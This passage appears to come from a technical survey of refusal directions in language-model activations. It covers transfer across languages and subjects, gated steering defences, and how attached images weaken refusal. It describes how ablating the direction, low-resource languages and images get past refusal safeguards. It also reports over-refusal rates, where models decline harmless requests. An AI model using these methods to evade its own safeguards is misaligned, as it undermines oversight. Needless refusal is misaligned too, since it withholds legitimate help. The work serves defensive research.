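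Another experiment fits the idea that activations move towards the harmless side. In six languages, Wang and colleagues took harmful prompts that the models had answered and subtracted from their activations the average difference between answered and refused harmful prompts. Compliance on these prompts fell from 100% to between 0 and 25%, so the models could still refuse most of them once the activations were moved back towards those of refused prompts.

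### Languages in which the model mostly answers

Yoruba was the only language in PolyRefuse in which the models mostly failed to refuse, so it was unclear whether its results were typical of such languages. Ivanova added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik and repeated the procedure on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Without steering, the model complied with 4.9% of harmful prompts in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik. Tajik has more speakers than Belarusian, so the number of speakers doesn't explain this ranking, but Belarusian has more text and language-processing tools and is close to Russian.

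Adding the English direction lowered compliance with harmful requests to about 1% in Belarusian, 41% in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik. Compliance fell by about twice as many percentage points in Bashkir and Tajik as in Belarusian, but it had started much higher in those two languages.

Ivanova also removed directions, and here the high starting rates make the results hard to read. If a model already complies with 92% of harmful Tajik prompts, removing even a perfect refusal direction can add only 8 points. She therefore divides the change by the room that was left:

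$$\Delta = \frac{c_{\text{after}} - c_{\text{before}}}{1 - c_{\text{before}}}$$

The compliance rates $c$ are fractions. Removing the English direction raised Tajik compliance from 0.920 to 0.991, so $\Delta = 0.071 / 0.080 = 0.89$. The direction accounted for nearly all of the refusal that remained. Her compliance rates give these values for all sixteen pairs:

| Direction estimated from | English prompts | Belarusian prompts | Bashkir prompts | Tajik prompts |
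|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Belarusian | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.13 | 0.56 |
| Bashkir | 0.01 | 0.26 | −1.30 | −0.91 |
| Tajik | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.00 |

Negative values of $\Delta$ need some care because $\Delta$ can't exceed 1 but can fall far below zero when the baseline compliance rate is high. At a baseline of 92%, a drop of only 8 points gives −1, whereas at English's baseline of 4.9%, a drop to zero compliance would give only −0.05. $\Delta$ is also noisy for Tajik, because 8% of 572 prompts is only 46, so each one moves $\Delta$ by about 0.02.

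Ivanova overstates her results when she concludes that directions from the strongly misaligned languages, Bashkir and Tajik, don't reliably change refusal in any language. Removing the Tajik direction raised compliance from 24.7% to 71.9% in Belarusian (95% confidence interval 68 to 76%) and from 4.9% to 33.2% in English (30 to 37%). Even removing the Bashkir direction raised Belarusian compliance to 43.9%.

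Both directions are much weaker than the English one. The Bashkir direction has almost no effect in English, and removing either direction does not noticeably raise compliance in Bashkir or Tajik. Removing the Bashkir direction lowered the model's compliance with harmful Bashkir prompts from 88% to 72%, although removing a refusal direction should raise it.

The Tajik direction's effect may also come partly from general damage to the model. Wang and colleagues removed two unsuitable difference vectors from Llama. One had no effect on refusal, but the other, from layer 3, cut refusal from 99% to 55% and accuracy on a science test from 52.4% to 32.8%. Ivanova followed their selection procedure, which rejects vectors that disturb the model's predictions too much, so damage on that scale is unlikely, but she doesn't report a comparable control.

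### What translation and filtering do to these results

Both studies relied on machine translation. If a request loses its harmful meaning in translation, the model should answer it, but the answer then counts as compliance. Wang and colleagues checked their translations by translating the prompts back into English and scoring how closely they matched the originals in meaning, out of 100. Dutch scored 91, Thai 82 and Yoruba 72. Ivanova reviewed her translations without native speakers of the three languages, by way of Russian, Turkish and Farsi, and had least confidence in the Bashkir ones.

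The classifier also checks only for refusal, so it can count a response as compliance even when the content is harmless. In Belarusian, Ivanova's model complied with about 24% of harmful prompts, but its attack success rate, which is meant to measure actual harm, was 16%.

Then there are the refusal words. To rank candidate directions, both studies used a score based on the first token of the reply:

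$$\text{refusal score} = \log \sum_{t \in R} p_t \; - \; \log \sum_{t \notin R} p_t$$

$R$ is the set of tokens that typically open a refusal in that language, and $p_t$ is the probability of token $t$. The score is negative when the tokens in $R$ have a combined probability below one half. Many of these tokens are words for "I", such as "Ich" in German and "Mo" or "Emi" in Yoruba, which can also begin a helpful answer. In a language where the model seldom refuses, there are also few refusals to collect these tokens from.

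The same score served as a filter. Before estimating a direction, Wang and colleagues dropped every harmful prompt with a negative score and then sampled 128 of those that remained. Neither they nor Ivanova report how many remained in each language, but we can make a rough estimate. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, extended PolyRefuse to 23 languages and give the pool as 260 harmful training prompts per language. If the original pool was the same size, and the filter kept prompts at the rate at which the model refused the test prompts, these numbers would have been left:

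| Language and model | Refusal rate | Prompts left of 260 |
|---|---|---|
| Belarusian, Qwen2.5 14B | 75.3% | 196 |
| Yoruba, Gemma 2 9B | 43.4% | 113 |
| Yoruba, Qwen2.5 7B | 26.0% | 68 |
| Yoruba, Llama 3.1 8B | 17.1% | 44 |
| Bashkir, Qwen2.5 14B | 12.1% | 31 |
| Tajik, Qwen2.5 14B | 8.0% | 21 |

Every language that produced a poor direction had an estimated sample smaller than 128. The real counts may be higher, since a first token can look like the start of a refusal when the full answer isn't one. Still, the poor directions from Yoruba, Bashkir and Tajik may partly reflect small samples, and a weakly separated language is noisy to begin with. Sample size can't fully explain the results, because the Tajik direction did better than the Bashkir one with an even smaller estimated sample.

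The filter also limits the finding that the directions are parallel. Before anyone estimates a direction, the filter removes the harmful prompts that the model answers, which are the ones a defence most needs to catch. The cosines therefore describe only harmful prompts that the model refuses in each language.

Ivanova tested only one model. The finding that a weak source language gives a weak direction has some support from other models, in which Wang and colleagues found the same for Yoruba. The detailed pattern for Bashkir and Tajik has no such support yet.

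### Similar directions and similar behaviour are different things

As in Bashkir, the English direction works in Tajik even though it is nearly perpendicular to the language's own direction. Removing the Tajik direction also raised compliance in English more than sixfold. The cosines are low partly because of the layer at which Ivanova measured them.

The opposite mismatch also occurs, where the direction stays nearly the same across languages but the gap between harmful and harmless prompts changes in length. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (Kompella and Mahajan, 2026) studied Sarvam-30B, an open reasoning model for English and the main Indian languages. It used 100 harmful prompts, each with a harmless twin on a similar subject, in English, Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam. At layer 11 of 19, the difference in means between harmful and harmless prompts had a cosine of about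 0.90 between English and each Indian language, and 0.95 among the Indian languages. Its length was 37.4 in English and 22 to 25 in the Indian languages, or about 60 to 67% of the English length.

They also computed a second direction, from the difference between responses in which the model refused and responses in which it complied. It was nearly at right angles to the first. When they added the first direction at layer 10 for every generated token, the model refused 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered, and 4% of harmless ones. Adding a random vector of equal length made it refuse about 13% of those harmful requests. The second direction separated refusals from answers cleanly in the data, but adding it didn't reliably produce refusals, so a direction can track refusal closely without controlling it. Sarvam-30B is a favourable case because its developers built it for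 these languages, and the study covered only six languages and one main model, so the 65% may not be typical.

The English refusal direction seems to hold much less well in African languages. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, 2026) compared it with directions from Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Native speakers corrected the machine translations, which removes one of the main doubts about the PolyRefuse studies. In Mistral, Llama and Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, eleven of the twelve cosine similarities were between −0.15 and 0.14. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at 0.46.

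They also report how much of the English direction each language retains, which combines the angle with the length of the gap:

$$\frac{\mathbf{r}_{\text{en}} \cdot \mathbf{r}_{\ell}}{\lVert \mathbf{r}_{\text{en}} \rVert^2} = \cos(\mathbf{r}_{\text{en}}, \mathbf{r}_{\ell}) \times \frac{\lVert \mathbf{r}_{\ell} \rVert}{\lVert \mathbf{r}_{\text{en}} \rVert}$$

Here $\mathbf{r}_{\text{en}}$ is the English direction and $\mathbf{r}_{\ell}$ is the direction in language $\ell$, both unnormalized. Swahili in Llama retains 27%, and every other pair retains less than 10%. Dividing by the cosine gives the length of the gap relative to English, which is $0.273 / 0.463 = 0.59$ for Swahili in Llama and between 0.28 and 0.60 for the other pairs. In these languages, the gap is shorter than in English and points in a different direction.

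Oppong and colleagues conclude that models have no universal representation of harm. Their data are weaker evidence about defences, because they never steered a model with the English direction, and Ivanova's results show that steering can work even when the cosine similarity is near zero. They also measured at a single layer and did not search for the best one in each language. In Amharic, the models split words into so many fragments that the activations may be distorted whether or not the prompt is harmful.

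### The scores move, and the threshold has to follow

How well a gate works in a new language depends on how prompts in that language score on the stored direction. Aziz and colleagues measured these scores in 23 languages on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, and grouped the languages by their share of Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful prompts in the ten best-represented languages, 78.9% in the next seven, and 43.9% in the last six (Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba). They refused only 9.8% of harmless prompts in the last group, so they still distinguished harmful prompts from harmless ones to some degree.

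A single direction, estimated from the ten best-represented languages together and used to score prompts in every language, had an AUROC above 0.85 in most of them, including several where the model seldom refuses. The scores themselves were lower, though. Harmful prompts in the last six languages were closer to the region where the models treat prompts as harmless, and making the models refuse took a larger amount of the direction.

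Aziz and colleagues take this to mean that the models recognise harm in these languages but fail to act on it. However, an AUROC of 0.85 is compatible with a much smaller gap as well as with scores that have moved. The shrunken gap in the worked example still gave an AUROC of 0.87.

Still, a threshold set on the ten well-represented languages was often badly placed for the others, especially in Qwen and Llama. Resetting it with one or two labelled prompts of each kind in the new language often helped. With so few prompts, keeping the old direction and replacing only its threshold usually worked better than estimating a new direction, which agrees with Ivanova's finding that the local directions are the poor ones.

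They then built a gate that adds the direction to prompts it classifies as harmful and removes it from prompts it classifies as harmless. It reads ten directions instead of one. They compared it with CAST, the gated method of Lee and colleagues, and AdaSteer, which adjusts the steering strength to each prompt, on the six least-represented languages. All three had 32 labelled prompts per class in the new language. The measure is the refusal rate on harmful prompts minus the refusal rate on harmless ones, in percentage points:

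| Method | Harmful minus harmless refusals | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Aziz and colleagues' gate | 54.5 | some harmful prompts get through even with the direction added |
| CAST | 33.6 | refuses too few harmful prompts |
| AdaSteer | 6.8 | refuses too many harmless prompts |

The new gate improved results for Qwen and Gemma even with a threshold set on well-represented languages, while Llama benefited from a threshold set on prompts in the target language. Calibration on one low-resource language also carried over to others worst in Llama. Its classifier's average F1, a score that penalizes both missed harmful prompts and false alarms, fell from 0.804 on the same language to 0.628 on a different one. In Gemma, the score barely changed (0.912 and 0.908).

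These results are hard to reconcile with those of Oppong and colleagues, who found a slightly negative cosine for Swahili in Qwen2.5, so the average harmful prompt scores no higher on the English direction than the average harmless one. Aziz and colleagues found AUROC well above chance for every language, including Swahili. The two studies used almost the same layer (16 and 15), so layer choice is unlikely to explain the difference. They used different prompts and different directions, one derived from English alone and the other from ten languages. Nobody has yet run both sets of prompts through the same test.

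### An English direction used as a defence

Faruna (2026), in *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages*, tested a defence calibrated only in English. It uses 100 harmful and 50 harmless English prompts to estimate a direction $\hat{\mathbf{v}}$ of length one, then sets a minimum for every prompt's position along it:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \max(0,\; \alpha - \mathbf{h} \cdot \hat{\mathbf{v}}) \, \hat{\mathbf{v}}$$

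A prompt that already scores above $\alpha$ stays where it is, and any other prompt moves up to $\alpha$. There is no test of whether the prompt is harmful. These are the results for Qwen2.5 7B with $\alpha$ at 70:

| Language | Change in refusal of harmful prompts | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Igala | +49 points | 6% |
| Igbo | +38 points | 10% |
| Swahili | +11 points | 12% |
| Yoruba | +35 points | 24% |
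| Hausa | +51 points | 50% |
| Arabic | −10 points | 0% |

The same direction at the same strength is a reasonable defence in Igala but unusable in Hausa, where the model refuses half of all harmless requests. A developer who tested it only in Igala would miss this problem. The results were worse on Llama 3 8B. Refusals of harmful Igala prompts rose by 81 points, but the model also refused every harmless one in that language.

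Some of the gains don't come from real refusals. Faruna checked 128 outputs by hand and found that most of the counted refusals from the smaller models were replies about not understanding the language. Only the 70-billion-parameter Llama mostly gave refusals that named the harm, and Faruna didn't measure how often it refused harmless prompts.

The Arabic results need particular caution. Faruna writes that the method fails in Arabic on every model, but an appendix lists a gain of 21 points on Llama 3 8B from a starting refusal rate of 90%. The resulting rate would be 111%, so at least one of the figures is wrong. The claimed general failure also conflicts with PolyRefuse, where Arabic refusals depended on the English direction as they did in other languages. Faruna used a different steering rule and different layers, and either could explain a bad result in Arabic even if the geometry of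 refusal is no different there.

Developers who can retrain the model can also train it to refuse in several languages. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026) introduces a refusal dataset in 12 European languages and compares training on English alone with training on several languages. Training on English alone wasn't enough to make models safe in the other languages, even for the same categories of harm. Training on several languages improved safety without reducing general performance. So even if a direction transfers well between languages, safety training may not transfer equally well.

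### Local phrasing, romanised spelling and mixed languages

Unlike Google Translate, people use local idioms, type Hindi or Bengali in Latin letters, and switch languages within a sentence. There is less evidence on these habits, and most of it is indirect.

Oppong and colleagues had native speakers rewrite each translated prompt with local references and expressions. Within each language, the direction from the rewritten prompts had a cosine of 0.95 to 0.996 with the direction from the literal translations, partly because they subtracted the same average for harmless prompts in both cases. But the rewriting did affect scores on the English direction. The literal versions scored higher in Hausa and Twi, while in Amharic the result depended on the model.

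Romanised spelling makes models worse at judging harm. In *BanglaShield* (2026), a benchmark of Bangla prompts, six language models classified requests as safe or unsafe. They labelled 47.0% of unsafe prompts as safe in Bangla script and 63.4% in romanised text. The worst affected, Command A+, labelled 87.8% of the romanised unsafe prompts as safe. The benchmark measured the models' stated judgements, not their activations.

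The loss may occur late in the model. *Scripts Through Time* (2026), a survey of transliteration, cites experiments in which models represented a concept in the same way whether the input was in native or romanised script. Similarly, in *Script Gap* (2025), models that sorted health messages from India by urgency performed 8.6% worse on romanised messages, although their written reasoning identified the right symptoms. If refusal works the same way, a stored direction could still separate harmful from harmless romanised prompts, but the model would need a stronger push to refuse. None of this work tested a refusal direction, so this is a guess for now, and there is even less evidence for dialects and mixed-language prompts.

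## Does a direction calibrated on one kind of request hold for other subjects?

Adding a refusal direction estimated from one kind of harmful request usually makes a model refuse other kinds too, but it also makes the model refuse more harmless requests. Recognising harmful requests on a new subject, as a gate must, is harder, partly because the harmful and harmless prompts in a typical calibration set differ in other ways besides harm.

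### What the usual contrast contains

Many calibration sets take their harmful prompts from AdvBench, a public list of requests for help with crimes and other harms, and their harmless prompts from Alpaca. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* uses this pairing, for example. AdvBench prompts tend to cover topics like hacking and weapons, while Alpaca prompts tend to cover topics like college and recipes. The two collections are also worded differently.

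The difference in means keeps all of this. As a rough model, suppose that harm, subject and wording each add their own vector to the activations. Then

$$\mathbf{r} = \mathbf{h} + (\mathbf{s}_H - \mathbf{s}_N) + (\mathbf{w}_H - \mathbf{w}_N)$$

where $\mathbf{h}$ is the contribution of harm, $\mathbf{s}_H$ and $\mathbf{s}_N$ are the average contributions of subject in the harmful and harmless sets, and $\mathbf{w}_H$ and $\mathbf{w}_N$ are those of wording. Real activations don't add up this neatly, but the equation shows why a new subject can cause trouble. If many of the harmful calibration prompts were about drugs, a pharmacist's harmless question about overdoses gets a higher score because of its subject.

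Harmless prompts on the same subjects as the harmful ones would cancel the subject term, but they can also make the difference between the two sets much smaller. Petrov (2026), in *On the Failure of Topic-Matched Contrast Baselines in Multi-Directional Refusal Abliteration*, reports that matching by topic made the difference about ten times smaller in one 2-billion-parameter model. Matching can still work, as it did for Kompella and Mahajan in Sarvam-30B.

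*False Sense of Security* (2025), by Wang, Wei and colleagues (not the group behind PolyRefuse), tests how much a classifier learns about harm from contrasts like these. The researchers trained support vector machines, which fit a boundary between two groups, on the last-layer activations of seven Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. Accuracy was above 98% when the test prompts came from the same collections as the training prompts. They then trained on Alpaca plus one harmful collection and tested on other harmful collections. The classifiers detected at most 31% of the harmful prompts in HarmBench and at most 43% in AdvBench. In some cases they detected almost none.

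Wording may explain much of this. ForbiddenQuestions, one of the two harmful training collections, consists of questions, while Alpaca and AdvBench consist mostly of commands. A classifier could separate ForbiddenQuestions from Alpaca by treating questions as harmful, and it would then label nearly everything in AdvBench harmless.

Another of their experiments supports the same conclusion. They had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of test prompts with something harmless but keep the grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The classifiers still labelled 63 to 92% of these prompts as harmful. When GPT-4o reworded the same harmless content, the classifiers got 83 to 100% of it right. Single words could also mislead the classifiers, which flagged 40 to 80% of the harmless prompts with alarming words in the XSTest test set, such as "How to kill a Python process".

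This is stronger evidence against the prompt sets than against refusal directions. A trained classifier can use any feature that separates its two training sets, and Wang, Wei and colleagues did not steer a model. A direction that partly reflects wording could still make the model refuse if it also contains the component that later layers respond to.

A forum analysis by a single author goes further and argues that the direction mostly tracks how typical an instruction looks. In nine models, whether a sentence was a command or a statement accounted for about eight times as much of the variation in scores as whether its content was harmful. But the author computed the direction from 15 pairs of stock phrases, such as "I can't" and "Of course", rather than from harmful and harmless prompts. The test used only 20 sets of sentences, and the author didn't try steering the models with the direction.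 The result is a good reason to control for grammar when choosing calibration prompts, but it doesn't establish what the usual refusal direction represents.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

The eleven directions that Joad and colleagues compared show how much the estimate depends on the harmful prompts. They built their prompt sets from four public collections:

- WildGuardMix supplied a general set of harmful requests.
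- SORRY-Bench supplied hate speech, help with crimes, inappropriate topics and unqualified professional advice.
- CoCoNot supplied safety-related requests and four kinds that a model should decline for other reasons, such as missing information or a task beyond its abilities.
- XSTest supplied a set for studying over-refusal.

All the sets except XSTest used harmless prompts from WildGuardMix.

In Gemma 2 9B, the cosines between the eleven directions ranged from −0.06 to 0.92. These are some of them:

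| | Crimes | Hate speech | Inappropriate topics | Professional advice | Missing information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General harm | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.13 |
| Crimes | | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Hate speech | | | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| Inappropriate topics | | | | 0.73 | 0.38 |
| Professional advice | | | | | 0.47 |

Sampling noise is too small to explain the differences. When Joad and colleagues estimated a direction twice from different prompts of the same kind, the average cosine between the two estimates was 0.96 to 0.99.

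The four SORRY-Bench sets are the closest comparison to a change of subject, and their directions are fairly similar (0.73 to 0.92). Requests with missing information, where harm isn't the reason to decline, give a much less similar direction.

The choice of harmless prompts probably affects these numbers. The four SORRY-Bench directions compare harmful prompts from SORRY-Bench with harmless prompts from WildGuardMix, so any difference in style between the two datasets becomes part of all four directions and makes them look more alike. The general-harm direction doesn't include this difference, because its harmful and harmless prompts both come from WildGuardMix. That could be why it is further from the SORRY-Bench directions than most of them are from one another.

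Joad and colleagues also checked whether the eleven directions only reflect different subjects. They had a language model label every prompt by subject and grouped the labels into 18 domains. Each of the eleven prompt sets covered many domains. Politics and law appeared in all eleven, and health and technology in ten each, so subject alone can't account for the differences between the directions.

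They then kept the subject and changed the reason for refusing. They had a language model rewrite the 32 prompts used to estimate a direction, for instance turning dangerous requests into ones the tested model couldn't carry out, and estimated the direction again. After steering with the new direction, 26 of 50 refusals cited the model's abilities, up from 6. Three other rewrites had smaller effects of the intended kind, and two had none. The estimate therefore depends at least partly on why the model refuses. If that holds more widely, a new subject with a familiar reason for refusing is a milder shift than a new reason. Medical and legal questions may be the harder case, because models often decline them by saying they aren't doctors or lawyers.

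### How different directions can have the same effect

Joad and colleagues steered Gemma along each direction and tested it on the same 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. Each cell gives the percentage of harmful prompts refused, then the percentage of harmless ones:

| Direction estimated from | Strength 10 | Strength 30 | Strength 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crimes | 95 / 22 | 98 / 66 | 100 / 100 |
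| Hate speech | 94 / 22 | 98 / 65 | 100 / 100 |
| Professional advice | 94 / 29 | 98 / 82 | 100 / 100 |
| Tasks beyond the model's abilities | 89 / 22 | 91 / 38 | 99 / 96 |
| Missing information | 94 / 20 | 92 / 38 | 98 / 88 |

The main results use a strength of 100, at which the model refuses nearly everything whichever direction is added. This saturation largely explains why the directions have near-identical effects. At a strength of 30, the eleven directions produced similar refusal of harmful prompts, from 91 to 99%, but over-refusal ranged from 38 to 82%. The directions have roughly the same trade-off between refusing harmful prompts and over-refusing, but the same strength puts them at different points on it. A developer who swaps one direction for another therefore has to choose the strength again.

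The figures at strength 10 call for caution. Joad and colleagues chose the test prompts so that the unsteered model refused half of each group, and they write that both refusal rates rise from there. Yet over-refusal at strength 10 is only 20 to 29%, well below the supposed starting point of 50%. Qwen 7B was an exception to the general pattern, since the missing-information direction left both rates almost unchanged, at 50% and 47%.

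A simple model explains how directions can differ and still have the same effect. Suppose that the later layers refuse according to a prompt's position along one line, and write $\mathbf{c}$ for the direction of that line, with length one. Two refusal directions might then be

$$\hat{\mathbf{r}}_A = 0.7\,\mathbf{c} + 0.71\,\mathbf{u}_A, \qquad \hat{\mathbf{r}}_B = 0.7\,\mathbf{c} + 0.71\,\mathbf{u}_B$$

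where $\mathbf{u}_A$ and $\mathbf{u}_B$ have length one and are at right angles to $\mathbf{c}$ and to each other. The cosine between the two directions is $0.7 \times 0.7 = 0.49$, about what Joad and colleagues typically found. But adding either of them at a strength of 10 moves the activation 7 units along $\mathbf{c}$, so both cause the same amount of refusal. A direction with a component of only 0.35 along $\mathbf{c}$ would need twice the strength. This fits the weaker effect of the missing-information and ability directions at strength 30.

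The components orthogonal to $\mathbf{c}$ could still affect the reason given for a refusal. When Joad and colleagues steered Gemma along the direction for tasks beyond its abilities, all 25 of the refusals they classified cited the model's limits. With the general-harm direction, all 25 cited safety. The split was less clean in Llama. A developer who uses a direction from another kind of refusal may therefore get the intended refusal rate but see the model explain its refusals incorrectly, for example by declining a dangerous request on the grounds that it lacks a physical body.

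Results from sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into simpler features, give this account some support. For each of the eleven sets, Joad and colleagues listed the 1,000 features most associated with refusal, and any two lists share most of their features. They also report that 878 to 893 features, depending on which of three layers is used, appear in all eleven lists. That count can't be right, because some pairs of lists in their own comparison share only 787, 767 and 731 features at those layers.

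Treating refusal as a single direction is still a simplification, because some refusals must depend on something else. After a direction estimated from safety prompts was removed, the models stopped refusing most requests about crime and hate speech but still declined many that were impossible or incomplete.

A gate may not transfer as well as steering does, because it measures only the part of the gap that lies along the calibrated direction, and that part shrinks when the gap points in a different direction for a new subject. With the gap, spread and threshold from the earlier worked example, a gate calibrated on crimes would miss 2.3% of requests about crimes, about 5% of hate speech requests and 12% of requests for unqualified professional advice. A gate calibrated on general harm would miss 48% of the professional-advice requests. These error rates use measured cosines but invented gaps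 and spreads, so they only illustrate how a direction can be good enough for steering but poor for detection.

### Steering on other collections of harmful requests

Kim and Han (2026), in *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations*, tested refusal steering on prompt collections other than the one used for calibration, though they mainly aimed to transfer a direction between models. They estimated a refusal direction in each of four models (Llama, Qwen, Phi and Gemma) from 100 harmful and 100 harmless WildJailbreak prompts. Because the models' activations have different numbers of dimensions, they described each direction by its similarity to the activations of 300 shared reference prompts. They then averaged the four descriptions and used the same reference prompts to convert the average into a direction for Mistral 7B.

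They then steered Mistral with the averaged direction, with a direction estimated from Mistral itself, and with a random one. The test sets were XSTest and JailbreakBench, another public collection of harmful requests. These are the refusal rates, in per cent:

| Test set | Direction | Strength −5 | Unsteered | Strength +5 | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | averaged | 22 | 33 | 65 | +43 |
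| JailbreakBench | Mistral's own | 10 | 33 | 54 | +44 |
| JailbreakBench | random | 40 | 33 | 47 | +7 |
| XSTest | averaged | 54 | 86 | 100 | +46 |
| XSTest | Mistral's own | 39 | 86 | 94 | +55 |
| XSTest | random | 86 | 86 | 88 | +2 |

Kim and Han emphasise the total change in refusal from steering against it to steering towards it, but a defence uses only the second half of that range. From the unsteered model to a strength of +5, the averaged direction raised refusal by 32 points on JailbreakBench and 14 on XSTest, while Mistral's own direction raised it by 21 and 8. The random direction raised it by 14 points on JailbreakBench. Mistral's own direction therefore ended only 6 or 7 points above the random one on each test set, which could be chance with about 100 prompts. The averaged direction had a clearer lead of 18 and 12 points.

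The order was reversed on WildJailbreak, where Mistral's own direction raised refusal from 81 to 89% and the averaged one raised it to 86%. Kim and Han suggest that averaging may help on new prompts by removing quirks of individual models. But the calibration prompts came from the same collection for every model, so averaging can't remove their quirks.

The measure of refusal is also loose. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, labelled the first 80 tokens of each answer as safe or unsafe, and every safe answer counted as a refusal, so an evasive or garbled answer would count too. Kim and Han don't report how often the steered model refused harmless prompts. Their reference prompts include some from XSTest, though none from the test split.

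These experiments show that, in one model, steering still works on requests from a different collection. They don't isolate the effect of subject, since both test sets cover a mixture of familiar harms in English.

Detection gave less consistent results. Kim and Han trained a classifier on the other four models and used it to separate harmful from harmless prompts in Mistral. Its AUROC was 0.97 on both WildJailbreak and XSTest but 0.70 on JailbreakBench. They attribute part of the drop to borderline prompts in JailbreakBench's harmless set, such as a request for a story whose main character uses heroin. Professional questions can be borderline in the same way.

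### Steering towards fewer refusals

A developer who moves a model into a new domain may find that it refuses too many legitimate questions, and steer it to refuse less. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé tested what else changes when steering reduces over-refusal. They compared five methods on four models with up to 8 billion parameters, and checked whether each model kept its general abilities, still refused ordinary harmful requests, and kept refusing them when the prompts were of a different kind from those used for calibration.

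Most of the methods reduced over-refusal, including on a second collection of harmless prompts. The models mostly kept their general abilities and still refused most ordinary harmful requests. But all four models refused harmful requests less reliably under shifted prompts, even when the calibration included harmful prompts to preserve refusal.

Goyal and Daumé suggest a geometric reason. In activation space, the shifted harmful prompts lay closer to the harmless ones than ordinary harmful prompts did. A vector that makes the model more willing to answer prompts in that region also affects the harmful prompts there. A hospital that reduced over-refusal for its staff and then checked only plainly worded harmful requests would probably miss the problem.

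### Medicine, law, security and tool-using agents

None of these studies calibrates a refusal direction on everyday harms and then tests it on medicine, law, computer security or agents that use tools, so their evidence on these subjects is indirect.

The professional-advice direction comes closest to testing medicine or law, but it comes from a pool of about 50 prompts that isn't limited to one profession. Its cosine with the general-harm direction was only 0.51, and at a strength of 30 it caused more over-refusal than any other direction. The harmless prompts in that test were general, so the result doesn't show how often a steered model would refuse a doctor or a lawyer. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* makes a broader comparison of subject domains, but its detectors detect compliance in the model's response, not harm in the request.

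Security is a particular problem because an attacker and a defender can make the same request. Whether a request is harmful may depend on whether the user has permission to test the network, and re-estimating the direction cannot supply that information if the prompt doesn't include it.

An agent may also encounter a harmful instruction in a web page or file it opens, rather than in the user's message, and it may cause harm through a series of steps that each look harmless. The directions above come from single requests, usually at the tokens just after the user's message, so it is unclear whether they would detect either kind of harm.

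### Conditional steering by subject

A developer could handle each subject separately. In the two-vector gate of Lee and colleagues, the vector that controls when to steer could come from prompts on one subject, such as medicine, while the vector that causes refusal stays the same for all subjects. *GAPS* lists several later methods that use trained classifiers or controllers to set when or how strongly to steer, and these could in principle also take the subject into account.

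Detecting the subject is not enough, however, because a gate that opened on every medical question would block the harmless ones too. The defence would still need a score for harm, and could use the subject to choose the threshold for it:

$$\text{steer if} \quad \mathbf{x} \cdot \hat{\mathbf{r}} > \tau_{s}$$

where $\tau_s$ is the threshold for subject $s$. This would correct a common offset between subjects with a few extra numbers and no new directions. If the gap has turned, each subject would need its own $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ as well, and a mistake about the subject would then apply the wrong direction as well as the wrong threshold.

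## What does attaching an image do to the direction?

Attaching an image shifts a prompt's activations in much the same direction whatever the image shows, and part of that shift is towards the activations of harmless text prompts. Subtracting the average shift restores some of the refusals that the image suppressed. It is unclear how many, because the broadest comparison of such defences reports two very different figures for the same model and layer.

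### How an image suppresses refusals

Attaching even a blank image can make a vision-language model much more likely to answer harmful requests unsafely. In *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2025) paired harmful written requests with benign images. LLaVA-1.5-7B, a widely studied open model, answered 61.5% of the requests unsafely with the original images, 56.9% with a blank image and 1.9% with no image. The requests made sense without a picture, so the images weren't the source of the harm. In a two-dimensional plot of the activations, prompts with an image (original, blank or noisy) clustered apart from text-only prompts.

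Their explanation is that developers train the image component separately from the language model, which learned to refuse from text. An image moves the activations outside the region where that training took effect.

Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, looked at which way the activations move. They collected harmful and harmless prompts with images, then made a text version of each by replacing the image with a caption that the model wrote itself. At every layer they trained a linear classifier to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. These are its approximate accuracies in the middle layers:

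| Classifier trained on | Tested on | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Text versions | Text versions | 90% |
| Text versions | Prompts with images | 60% |
| Prompts with images | Prompts with images | 65% |

The classifier that scored 60% labelled about 95% of the harmless image prompts as harmless, but also about 70% of the harmful ones. An offset towards the harmless side would produce this pattern, and Zou and colleagues call the effect "safety perception distortion". But an offset can't explain the last row, where the classifier reached only 65% even with image prompts in its training data. The gap between harmful and harmless prompts must also have shrunk relative to the spread within each group, at least at the last token, where they measured it.

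The harmful prompts came from MM-SafetyBench, a collection of image attacks, and the harmless ones came from LLaVA's own training questions about pictures. Some of the movement towards "the harmless side" may therefore be movement towards ordinary questions about pictures.

Zou and colleagues also compared the shift caused by the image with the direction from harmful to harmless text. The cosine similarity between the two was above 0.7 for attacks that succeeded and below 0.2 for attacks that failed, and it was positive for blank images. This supports their account, but the comparison rests on four groups of prompts, two of which they had defined by whether the attack worked.

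### ShiftDC, step by step

The defence that Zou and colleagues built on these findings, ShiftDC, removes only the part of the image's shift that lies along the refusal direction. In the first version of the paper, from February 2025, it works like this:

1. Before use, the developer computes the difference in means $\mathbf{s}$ between harmless and harmful text prompts. This is the refusal direction with its sign reversed.
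2. When a user sends a prompt with an image, the model writes a caption for the image, with the request in view.
3. The software runs the prompt again with the caption in place of the image, and records the last token's activation, $\mathbf{x}_{\text{caption}}$.
4. It subtracts this from the activation with the image, which gives the image's shift, $\mathbf{m}$.
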